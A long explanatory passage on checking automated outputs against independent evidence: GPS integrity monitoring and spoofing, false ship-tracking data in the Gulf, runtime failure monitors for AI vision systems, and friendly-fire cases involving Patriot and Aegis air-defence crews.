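In the second case, the residuals are −13, −20, −14, −17 and 64, and their squares add up to 5,150. Leaving out the fifth reading brings the test value back down to 1.2, but it stays above 180 if any other reading is left out, so the software can identify the bad reading and drop it.

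In the third case, the average is 80 metres wrong, but the test value is the same as it would be without a fault. The test measures only whether the readings agree with one another, and a fault that looks just like a real change of position does not affect that agreement.

### Protection level and time to alert

A passed test does not rule out a small fault in a single signal either. The protection level gives an upper bound on the position error in that case, with a stated probability. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains how a receiver calculates it. The receiver finds the satellite whose error would move the position furthest for a given rise in the test value. It then assumes that this satellite has the largest fault the test is likely to miss, and adds a margin for ordinary noise in the other signals.

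In the road example, the test would miss a fault of about 46 metres in one reading about once in 1,000 times. Such a fault would move the average by a fifth of its size, or about 9 metres. Adding a noise margin of about 10 metres gives a protection level of roughly 20 metres.

The receiver compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for what the aircraft is doing. For LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach down to about 200 feet above the runway, the limits are 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically. If the protection level is higher than the limit, the pilot must not rely on the system for that approach, even if the position happens to be right.

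The time to alert is the longest a dangerous error may last before the pilot gets a warning. For LPV-200 it is 6 seconds, and the chance of a dangerous error without a timely warning must stay below 2 in 10 million per approach. Classic RAIM cannot meet these limits alone, so aircraft on these approaches also use corrections from a ground network that monitors the satellites.

The organisations that run the satellites have their own time to alert, which Inside GNSS's *What commitments have the various constellation providers made to GNSS users* gives as 10 seconds for every constellation it lists except Europe's Galileo. This figure defines which errors count as faults, but does not guarantee that controllers will catch every fault in that time. The FAA warns that controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad transmission, so the receiver needs its own check.

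RAIM gives pilots one warning when the satellite signals are inconsistent, so the position may be wrong, and a different warning when there are too few satellites to run the test, so the position may be fine but can't be checked. Many displays of AI output don't make this distinction, so an operator can't tell whether a label passed a check or was never checked.

### When every signal is false

Classic RAIM assumes that at most one signal is faulty at a time. This is reasonable for equipment failures, since satellites seldom break down together, but an enemy can falsify all the signals at once. Jamming drowns out the signals with noise, which the crew will usually notice because the position degrades or disappears. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position. According to Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing*, a page from an avionics manual, complete spoofing affects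 every signal the receiver is using.

This is the third case in the table. If a spoofer shifts all the signals consistently, the residuals stay small, and the receiver in the road example would still report a protection level of 20 metres even though its position was wrong by 80 metres. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026) warns that a fully captured receiver can mislead the crew for as long as the false signals last.

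Garmin tells pilots to look for signs of a false GPS position, mostly by comparing GPS with other instruments. An aircraft's airspeed and heading, adjusted for the expected wind, should roughly match its GPS speed and direction over the ground. If they do not, or if the computer suddenly calculates an impossible wind, the GPS position may be false.

US rules do not always require pilots to make that comparison. Aircraft flying on instruments with basic GPS must carry another means of navigation, but the FAA does not require pilots to monitor it actively while RAIM is available. A well-spoofed receiver still shows RAIM as available, so pilots can follow the rule without checking the other instrument.

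The FAA also requires airlines to have two independent navigation systems, and what counts as independent depends on where the aircraft is. More than 50 nautical miles from shore, two GPS-based systems can qualify, because the FAA considers the risk of interference there to be low. Closer to shore, the second system must not use GPS. A second GPS set protects against a broken receiver but not against spoofing, because the same false signal can deceive both sets.

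### Warships that were not there

At sea, a false position on one ship's display spreads to other displays. Most large ships on international voyages must use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. Nearby ships use these broadcasts to avoid collisions, and tracking companies use them to map shipping worldwide.

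The position in a ship's AIS broadcast normally comes from its satellite-navigation receiver, so a ship whose receiver is spoofed unintentionally broadcasts a false position. A crew can also falsify its own broadcast. Scientific American describes a tanker whose AIS signal placed it off Guyana while satellite images showed it near Venezuela. Someone can also invent a track for a ship that is not broadcasting.

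Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes a large case of invented tracks. In February 2021, nine Swedish warships appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks looked plausible and used the ships' real identification numbers. AIS messages contain much more than a position, and analysts found a pattern in the other data that distinguished the false messages from real ones. They searched a global database for the same pattern and found nearly 100 US and European naval vessels with suspect tracks.

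The analysts then compared tracks with satellite images taken at the same moment and confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. One track showed the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre US survey ship, on its way to the Baltic. A radar image of its reported position showed no such ship, although it did show two fishing trawlers of 27 and 35 metres nearby. Other tracks put a British aircraft carrier and five other warships off Ireland, but an optical image showed none of them there.

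An empty patch of sea counts as evidence only if the satellite would have detected a ship there. The analysts tested this by looking up the same vessels at times when their AIS messages looked normal, and found a ship in the right place every time. Many of the other suspect tracks remained unconfirmed because no satellite had passed at the right moment.

An easier check was to look at which antenna had received the message. Shore antennas usually pick up AIS signals from at most about 60 miles away, but a station in Gdynia, Poland, had reported a ship near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away. Software can run this check instantly if the tracking company records which antenna received each message. The check does not catch every false position, because nearby stations reported some of them.

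False tracks like these could start a fight. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* sailing to Russian-occupied Crimea while a live webcam showed it docked in Odesa. A few days later the ship did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces fired warning shots. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the ship had not been broadcasting its true position during that voyage, a false track could have shown it coming closer or manoeuvring aggressively.

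### The Gulf in 2025 and 2026

Michelle Wiese Bockmann, an analyst at the maritime intelligence company Windward, saw GPS interference near the Strait of Hormuz during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025. The United States and its allies went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Greek newspaper report *Παρεμβολές GPS* (Ta Nea, 2026) quotes her calling the interference that March "a new level". The Indian Express' *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz* reports that by 7 March Windward was counting more than 1,650 affected vessels across the region, 55% more than a week earlier.

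Many of these ships appeared in circles or on land, which made the error obvious. But *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates began to appear in straight lines heading for the strait. MarineTraffic, a ship-tracking service, identified these tracks as false because they did not match the headings the ships were reporting. A map that showed only positions would not have revealed the mismatch.

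It is not clear who was responsible. Military analysts strongly suspected Iran, but The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that the UAE and Qatar may also have been jamming signals, which could protect them from satellite-guided weapons. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that the interference was still going on in November, when shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

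Later that month, a supertanker that probably does not exist, the *Khat Shekan*, appeared to sail past the US naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that analysts grew suspicious because the ship had no permanent International Maritime Organization number, no recorded voyages before that weekend and no entry on several other tracking platforms. Anyone can make these checks in minutes without a sensor. They would not have exposed the false warship tracks, because those used the identities of real ships.

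### Radar, satellite images and direction finding

Three kinds of sensor can test an AIS position. Radar can show whether an object is at the reported position. A satellite radar image shows whether one was there when the satellite passed. Radio direction finding locates the transmitter by measuring the direction of its signal from two or more receivers and finding where the lines cross.

| Cross-check | Delay | Coverage | What defeats it |
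|---|---|---|---|
| Ship or coastal radar | Seconds | To the horizon: about 24 nautical miles if the antenna and the target are both 30 metres high | Jamming, rough seas, land in the way, several ships close together |
| Satellite radar image | Hours to days; Europe's Sentinel-1 covered a given place in Europe about every other day in 2021 | Large areas, by night and through cloud; reliable for ships over 50 metres | A track that falls between two passes, rough seas, small vessels |
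| Radio direction finding | Seconds, if receivers are already in place | Within radio range, about 60 miles for a shore antenna | Radio silence, a false transmitter at the claimed position |

Satellite images can help with a decision due within a minute only if one is already available. Radar is the natural choice, but it is not fully independent. Schuler reports that an EU maritime security centre found the interference in the Gulf was also disrupting radar. A ship's radar also measures where other objects are relative to the ship, so if the software uses a spoofed GPS position to plot them on a chart, every echo will be in the wrong place. Crews can often notice this because the radar's outline of the coast no longer lines up with the chart.

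Direction finding works well against a real ship that broadcasts a false position, because the signal still comes from the ship. It can also locate the source of interference. In *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, Jacobs describes a team that found jammers in Ukraine by measuring satellite signals with smartphones on drones. But if someone feeds invented data straight into a tracking website, there is no signal to locate.

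A ship that switches off AIS remains visible to radar and satellites, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, but it is harder to identify. None of these sensors can establish what a ship is carrying, which was the disputed point in the later case of a Chinese ship.

### Residual tests for AI cameras

The residual test applies to AI most directly when a correct output must fit known geometry. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a landing camera. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Because the runway's dimensions are known, one badly misplaced corner usually means that no aircraft position fits all four.

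They tested this by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place in the network's output. The residuals for these altered cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. The networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. As with GPS, the test gets weaker as the errors become more alike, and it cannot detect the fault if all the corners shift together consistently.

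*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) added protection levels, which are bounds on the error. In a simulated approach 1 kilometre from the runway, the bound along the flight path was more than 400 metres with four marked points but less than 26 metres with 30. The calculation assumes that each point fails independently, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because there are no measured failure rates for such networks. Independence is a large assumption because all the points come from one network and one image, so fog or an unusual runway marking could displace many of them together.

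### Monitors for detection and identity

Labels such as "rocket launcher" or "water lorry" are harder to test because there is no equation that a correct label must satisfy. Runtime monitors for object detection therefore look for indirect signs that a label may be wrong. One approach, out-of-distribution detection, tests whether an input is unlike the training data. A simple version stores a numerical summary of each training image and raises an alarm if a new image's summary is far from even the nearest stored ones.

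But an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily harder to label than a familiar one. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict an object detector's failures instead. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with a general-purpose vision model's summary of the same image, and rejects the image if the two diverge. On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. A nearest-neighbour monitor raised the figure only to 65.1%, probably because many of the missed people were in ordinary-looking photographs.

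The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six types, including sketches, paintings and bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The figure was highest, at 71.4%, for bad weather, the type most relevant to a military user. The monitor uses the same camera as the detector, and gaps in its own training data can make it fail in the same unfamiliar conditions.

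Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how many false alarms come with a high detection rate. Their monitor is designed to flag frames in which a detector misses a road user. The detector uses lidar, which measures distance with a laser. It missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or about 15%. To catch 95% of these failures, the monitor also raised false alarms on 76% of the frames with no misses.

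At that setting it would give about 870 true alarms and 3,870 false ones, so the chance of a missed object after an alarm is 18%, barely above the 15% chance before the check. Getting no alarm is more informative because it lowers the chance to about 4%, but only about a fifth of frames produce no alarm. If designers accept catching only half of the failures, false alarms fall to 24% of good frames, and about 27% of alarms are true.

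The final stage of this monitor takes 0.16 milliseconds, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. The delay that matters is the time between the start of a failure and the monitor's reaction. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) measured this delay for software agents in simulated tasks. The fastest detector took an average of 49 steps to raise an alarm, and the next fastest took 109. Detectors that were good at telling abnormal from normal behaviour were not always quick.

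*RESCUE* (2026) tested whether alarms about AI-controlled robots came in time to save the task. Among the failures where this could be measured, every monitor in the main test raised more than half of its alarms after recovery had become impossible. This was partly because that point often came so early that a randomly timed alarm would usually have been late too. One monitor designed for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% in the test. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) kept false alarms to 8–9% in simulation by adjusting its threshold during use, but they rose to 19–37% when several conditions changed together.

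A monitor can also compare sensors. It maps each radar echo onto the camera image and raises an alarm if the radar has found a solid object where the camera's detector finds nothing. Yatbaz and colleagues note that adding sensors purely for monitoring is not always worth the cost, but that objection is weaker for the many military platforms that already carry both radar and cameras. However, as with the water lorry, radar does little to check what an object is.

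### What to do after an alarm

When an alarm goes off in civil aviation, the pilot has a known fallback, which is to use other instruments or break off the approach. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a machine could make a risk-minimising manoeuvre, such as pulling over, or ask a human operator. An air-defence crew may have no equivalent, because holding fire could let a missile through and firing could kill a friendly crew.

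The system can at least withdraw only the claim in doubt. If the monitor flags an object's identity as doubtful, the display should keep the object's position and speed and change the label to "unknown". It should also show whether a check failed or could not be run, as RAIM does. The crew can then turn to a source chosen in advance for that fault, and meanwhile take reversible steps, such as preparing to fire or warning people to take shelter.

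If time runs out before the doubt is resolved, someone still has to choose. A simple rule is to fire only if the chance that the object is hostile exceeds

**W ÷ (W + M)**

where *W* is the harm of firing at a friendly or civilian object and *M* is the harm of failing to stop a hostile one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly firing is nine times worse, it is 90%. Suppose the tool gave a 95% chance that the object was hostile, and the remaining evidence supports only 60% once the crew discounts the tool. They should still fire under the first threshold but not under the second.

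Nobody can weigh those harms properly in ten seconds, so commanders need to set the threshold beforehand. They also need to know how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it sounds on three-quarters of good frames, the crew will spend most of its time in the fallback mode or learn to ignore the alarm. Aviation again offers a model for planning ahead. If a forecast shows too few satellites will be available for RAIM, the FAA requires the flight to use other approved equipment, take another route, leave later or cancel.

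## Air-defence crews: Patriot batteries in 2003 and the warships Vincennes and Gettysburg

An air-defence crew often has only a minute or two to decide whether an object on its radar is hostile or friendly. It cannot break off and try again, as a pilot can after a navigation alarm. The crew usually cross-checks with IFF, a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.

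A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would need the current codes to produce one. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because although a missile does not reply, neither does a friendly aircraft whose transponder has lost power, or an airliner, which does not carry the military encrypted mode. A reply can also reach a ship's antenna but not get through the ship's computers.

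These cases involve Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile system, and Aegis, the Navy's shipboard one. Both are automated systems that classify objects using rules engineers wrote, rather than rules learned from data.

### The Tornado: one silence counted twice

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

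The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The software had already counted the Tornado's lack of a reply as evidence that it was a missile, so the crew learned little when they challenged the aircraft and took the missing reply as confirmation.

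The flight-path criteria were also very broad, because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A rough calculation shows how much that breadth can matter. Suppose that 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every hostile missile, that 2% of them do not answer IFF, and that 1% of the silent ones happen to fly like a missile. For each real missile, there are then 80 silent friendly aircraft, of which 0.8 on average match the criteria. An object that matches the criteria and does not answer IFF therefore has a 56% chance of being a missile (1 / 1.8). A second challenge would not change this, since a transponder without power will stay silent. If tighter criteria matched only 1 in 1,000 of the silent friendly aircraft,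 the probability would be 93%.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before engine start, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also logged no fault, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The navigator checked the switches at the right times. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew never knew they needed the procedure for returning without IFF.

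The battery's own IFF could send the encrypted Mode 4 challenge but not Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled every mode, loading the codes would not have helped, and the two modes were not independent checks.

The crew had very little information beyond the Patriot display. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

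The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had held fire, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Waiting would therefore have given them a check that didn't depend on the faulty transponder, but it would have been dangerous if a real missile had been aimed at their radar. Their training also discouraged waiting. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises focused on generic threats and gave little attention to spotting false alarms.

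### The F/A-18 and the automatic mode

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot fired on the radar, according to FlightGlobal. On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004).

Paul Scharre describes the second shoot-down in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without further orders once the launchers were ready.

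Making the launchers ready was supposed to be reversible, like starting the bombers' engines during the nuclear alarm of June 1980, but in automatic mode it was the last human action before launch. A crew can use preparation to gain time for a check only if it knows which mode the system is in.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles, with nine engagements, but noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. It put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

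The task force found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. It also rejected the assumption that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft routinely shared and matched their tracks. The necessary links and software did not exist, so a battery could have little tracking data beyond its own. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

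John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shoot-downs, when a general asked why operators had trusted the machine so uncritically. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley wrote that tests had revealed the risk of misclassified tracks long before the war. The Army had not fixed the software adequately or prepared crews for the problem.

Hawley's team recommended changing both the operator's job and the training. People are bad at watching an automatic process in which they almost never have to intervene, and crews do not learn from routine drills when to doubt it. A nominal veto is of little use to an operator who has never practised on false tracks and has no other source to consult.

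### The Vincennes: correct data and a wrong reading

The computer system's data were correct on the cruiser USS *Vincennes*. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

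Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which reconstructed events from the ship's recordings. These show the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civil IFF code, but operators in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and directs the fighting, reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

An operator had reported a military IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s. According to Fogarty, the operator had left the equipment set to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas and had probably picked up a real reply from a different aircraft, a military one on the ground. An IFF reply is a useful check on a track only if it comes from the tracked object.

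The crew could have caught the mistake from the aircraft's altitude, but the ship's large screens did not show altitude. Operators had to read successive figures from a small display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the figures to match. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

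People who want a human check on military AI often cite Stanislav Petrov, who doubted a false warning in 1983, but machines can also check people. On the *Vincennes*, human judgement introduced the error, and a simple program that compared the word "descending" with the recorded altitudes could have contradicted the operators within seconds.

Whether a person makes a decision safer depends on what they add to the machine's output. Petrov added an understanding of how a nuclear war would probably begin. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had almost nothing to add, because they were looking at the symbol the machine displayed. The crew of the *Vincennes* added a mistaken expectation formed in a gunfight.

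The frigate *Sides*, which was nearby, was also tracking the airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing and did not consider it a threat. Carlson later told interviewers he had wondered whether the *Vincennes*, with its Aegis system and intelligence team, knew something that the *Sides* did not. The *Vincennes* crew's confidence discouraged a correct objection, although their own equipment also showed the aircraft climbing.

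### The Gettysburg: several identification aids failing together

On 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down an F/A-18F from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. *Gettysburg* had a far more modern version of Aegis than *Vincennes* and could draw on sensors across a network of ships and aircraft. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* says this made the mistake "all the more puzzling".

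The carrier's strike group had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen and was under attack from their drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which commanded the group's air defence, mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for persistently speaking up when someone is about to make a mistake. The short official summary does not mention the equipment, but the full investigation does. The Navy heavily redacted the investigation before releasing it, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* notes.

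CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, reports that USS Gettysburg deployed with known problems in three systems central to identifying aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quote the investigators on how these and other aids were working before the shoot-down.

| Aid | What it should have provided | Its condition |
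|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from each jet | Intermittent faults: out-of-date replies on screen, encrypted Mode 5 replies not shown, replies not matched to shared tracks |
| Link 16, a radio data network | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which pools radar data | Tracks from other ships and aircraft | Known faults since deployment |
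| The ship's SPY-1 radar | An unbroken track of each jet | Coverage reduced while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the firing |
| E-2D radar aircraft | A view from above | Radar trouble |

The gap in radar coverage mattered for identifying the jet as well as locating it. Once a crew has labelled a jet as friendly, the label can stay with its track for as long as the radar follows it. If the radar loses the jet and finds it again, the crew may have to identify it again, which is quick when IFF is working.

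The people on watch did not know that IFF was failing, because others had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Observers on the *Gettysburg* also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had not helped plan the strike, and that night's air-defence briefing had not reached every unit. The crew tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

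Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes how the aids could fail together in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings, so his details about that night remain unconfirmed. According to Eyer, an operator did receive a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar. He says another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer.

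Eyer also says that Aegis's command-and-decision software was holding up three kinds of message: IFF replies, the jets' own position reports and reports on radar emissions. If so, one software fault could block three ways of identifying the jet, even though they used different physical signals. The 1979 nuclear alarm followed the same pattern, with displays in different places showing the output of the same computers. The senior officers who briefed reporters confirmed part of Eyer's account, saying that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems existed across the fleet.

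Others in the strike group had better information than the *Gettysburg*'s captain. At 11:25 p.m. UTC, the group's legal adviser noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an anti-ship missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The two launches took place within about a minute, but the group's battle watch captain, who could have ordered a ceasefire, did not do so for almost five minutes. People on the cruiser missed or ignored calls to cease fire.

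Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that people across the group had the information and the time to prevent the incident. The investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. AP reports that they also faulted the sailors in the combat centre for relying too much on technology.

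The people on watch believed the system was working, so that last criticism should not treat them like sailors who trust a system they know is broken. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on responsibility in human-AI teams, argues that a misinformed person is not morally blameworthy unless they did something that kept them uninformed. The investigators' case against the captain also depends on this point, because they held that the captain had been able to understand and reduce the effects of both the faulty equipment and the crew's weak skills.

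Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised the Navy to give the report to dozens of units and commands so that they could change their policies and practices. Officials said the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis faults since the incident and had started 15 training initiatives. Redactions hide many of the investigators' conclusions. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group from poor equipment and insufficient practice.

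American forces have continued to misidentify their own aircraft. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that another US aircraft mistakenly targeted an F-16 on 4 December 2026, forcing its pilot to eject, and that three US jets had been shot down by mistake in Kuwait in March. The December case is still under investigation, and the military has not said what part IFF played.

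### How Patriot and Aegis divide the work

Patriot and Aegis can both detect, track and classify objects and guide missiles to them, and they have automatic and less automatic modes. They differ mainly in who sets the rules and how many people see the tactical picture. A Patriot control van has room for about three people. A cruiser's combat centre holds about two dozen, with separate operators for radar, IFF and electronic signals, and the captain is usually there or nearby.

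Scharre writes that an Aegis crew can set rules in advance for the threats it expects and choose how much of an engagement to automate. For example, it might allow automatic fire at fast, low objects coming from one direction and require a human order for everything else. In 2003, Patriot crews used criteria that engineers had written to cover threats worldwide. This is why the RAF board could recommend narrower criteria, while the Navy's investigators concentrated on people and communications.

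A valid IFF reply works as a veto in both Patriot and Aegis. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have stopped Patriot from classifying the Tornado as a missile. Eyer writes that Aegis automatically sends a challenge before any missile launch and will not fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. The rule is well designed because an enemy cannot easily fake the reply and the test takes almost no time. But if the transponder, the codes or the software fails, no valid reply arrives to stop the engagement, and it continues as if the crew had checked and found an enemy.

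The larger Aegis crew has more sources of information and should be better at catching mistakes, but only if its members share what they know. On the *Vincennes*, they repeated a wrong report to one another while the correct altitude was available in the same room. If Eyer's account is right, different operators on the *Gettysburg* had different pieces of evidence that the jet was friendly, but none of it reached the captain in time.

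Silence is also ambiguous under the Navy's "command by negation". A warfare commander such as the *Gettysburg*'s captain can act without waiting for approval, and the admiral's staff steps in only to stop a mistake. This saves time against a real missile, but if the staff says nothing, the captain cannot tell whether it has checked a target and agrees or has not looked at it.

| | Tornado, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 | F/A-18F, 2024 |
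|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong identity | Patriot's classification criteria | The crew's reading of correct data | The crew's judgement, with faulty aids |
| What went wrong with IFF | The aircraft did not reply | The crew credited another aircraft's reply to the airliner | The ship's system showed replies late or not at all |
| Evidence elsewhere | The wider air picture at headquarters | The frigate *Sides* and the ship's own altitude data | Strike group staff and other operators |
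| Time | About 1 minute | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Enough to prevent it, according to investigators |

The times in the last row do not alone explain the outcomes. The crew with the least time had the strongest excuse for skipping a second check. People near the other two crews knew the right answer and could have passed it on in a few spoken words.

### What a second source of identity needs

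A second source of identity needs a working link to the person who decides, and that link should bypass the equipment that might be at fault. An IFF reply, a position report and a radar-emission report are no longer independent checks once they enter the same software. A voice call from the aircraft or the carrier takes another route, but it competes with other calls on the circuit. Eyer reports that someone on the carrier did broadcast that the jet was friendly, but not persistently enough to be heard over the noise.

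The crew also has to know how well the source is working. Suppose that everything apart from IFF suggests a 10% chance that an object is hostile, and that hostile objects never reply. If the object doesn't reply, the chance that it is hostile depends on how often the crew fails to receive replies from friendly objects.

| Share of friendly aircraft whose replies do not reach the operator | Chance that a silent object is hostile |
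|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the unreported faults on the *Gettysburg* mattered. A screen that shows only "no reply" looks the same in all four rows, so a crew can believe it is in the first row when it is really in the third. It will then treat silence as near-proof of an enemy, although more than four in five of the silent objects are friends. In the last row the equipment is dead, so silence doesn't help the crew tell friends from enemies.

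A display could tell them apart by continuously testing the equipment against aircraft whose identity the crew already knows. If ten known friends are in the air and only five show valid replies, the system should warn that it is missing half of them and stop treating a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A satellite-navigation receiver similarly distinguishes a failed test from one it cannot run.

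After the Tornado's loss, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure. The first measure would test the whole IFF chain in flight. The transponder had been checked on the ground, but the fault either appeared later or escaped that check.

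Finally, someone must have the authority to act when the sources disagree. The strike group's legal adviser saw friendly tracks, but stopping a missile required an order from an officer with command authority. One remedy is to agree beforehand that if anyone specifically reports a friendly aircraft on the target's track, the crew will pause the engagement until the captain or a named deputy has resolved the disagreement.

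Under such a rule, a mistaken report would delay fire at a real missile, and in a mass attack several reports may arrive together. Commanders could limit the pause to a fixed number of seconds, or apply it only to objects that are still far enough away. There was perhaps a minute between the launches, so an objection about the second F/A-18 would have had to reach the captain almost immediately, and officers would not have had time to work out a rule that night.

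### From written rules to learned ones

The problems with links, equipment health and authority do not depend on how the software classifies an object, so they also apply to machine learning. The double counting in the Tornado case does too. If a learned classifier uses the IFF result as an input, a crew that then checks its classification against the IFF display is partly counting the same evidence twice. The system should show the crew which evidence the model has used.

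The rule that a valid friendly reply blocks a launch can also stay in place, provided that it sits outside the model and applies regardless of the model's score. This protects friendly aircraft with working transponders, but not an airliner like flight 655, which cannot give an encrypted reply. An airliner's safety depends on other evidence, such as its civil code, altitude and published route.

Other lessons carry over less well to learned classifiers. The RAF board could read Patriot's criteria and explain in a sentence why a descending Tornado met them, but a learned classifier has no list of criteria to read. Devitt describes a model trained on medical scans that learned to treat lying down as a sign of severe Covid, because the sickest patients had been scanned lying down. A model trained mostly on friendly jets in normal flight might learn a similar shortcut and fail on a jet that returns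 low, late or damaged. Devitt also points out that databases of military objects are much smaller than those of everyday things, so there are fewer examples for training a model or finding its shortcuts.

A trained classifier is also harder to repair than a written rule. Engineers can narrow a rule and work out which other objects the change will affect. Retraining a classifier on examples of descending Tornados may stop it misclassifying them but also change how it labels aircraft it used to recognise, so testers would have to repeat the earlier tests as well as add new ones.

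## Experiments on how people use machine advice when time is short

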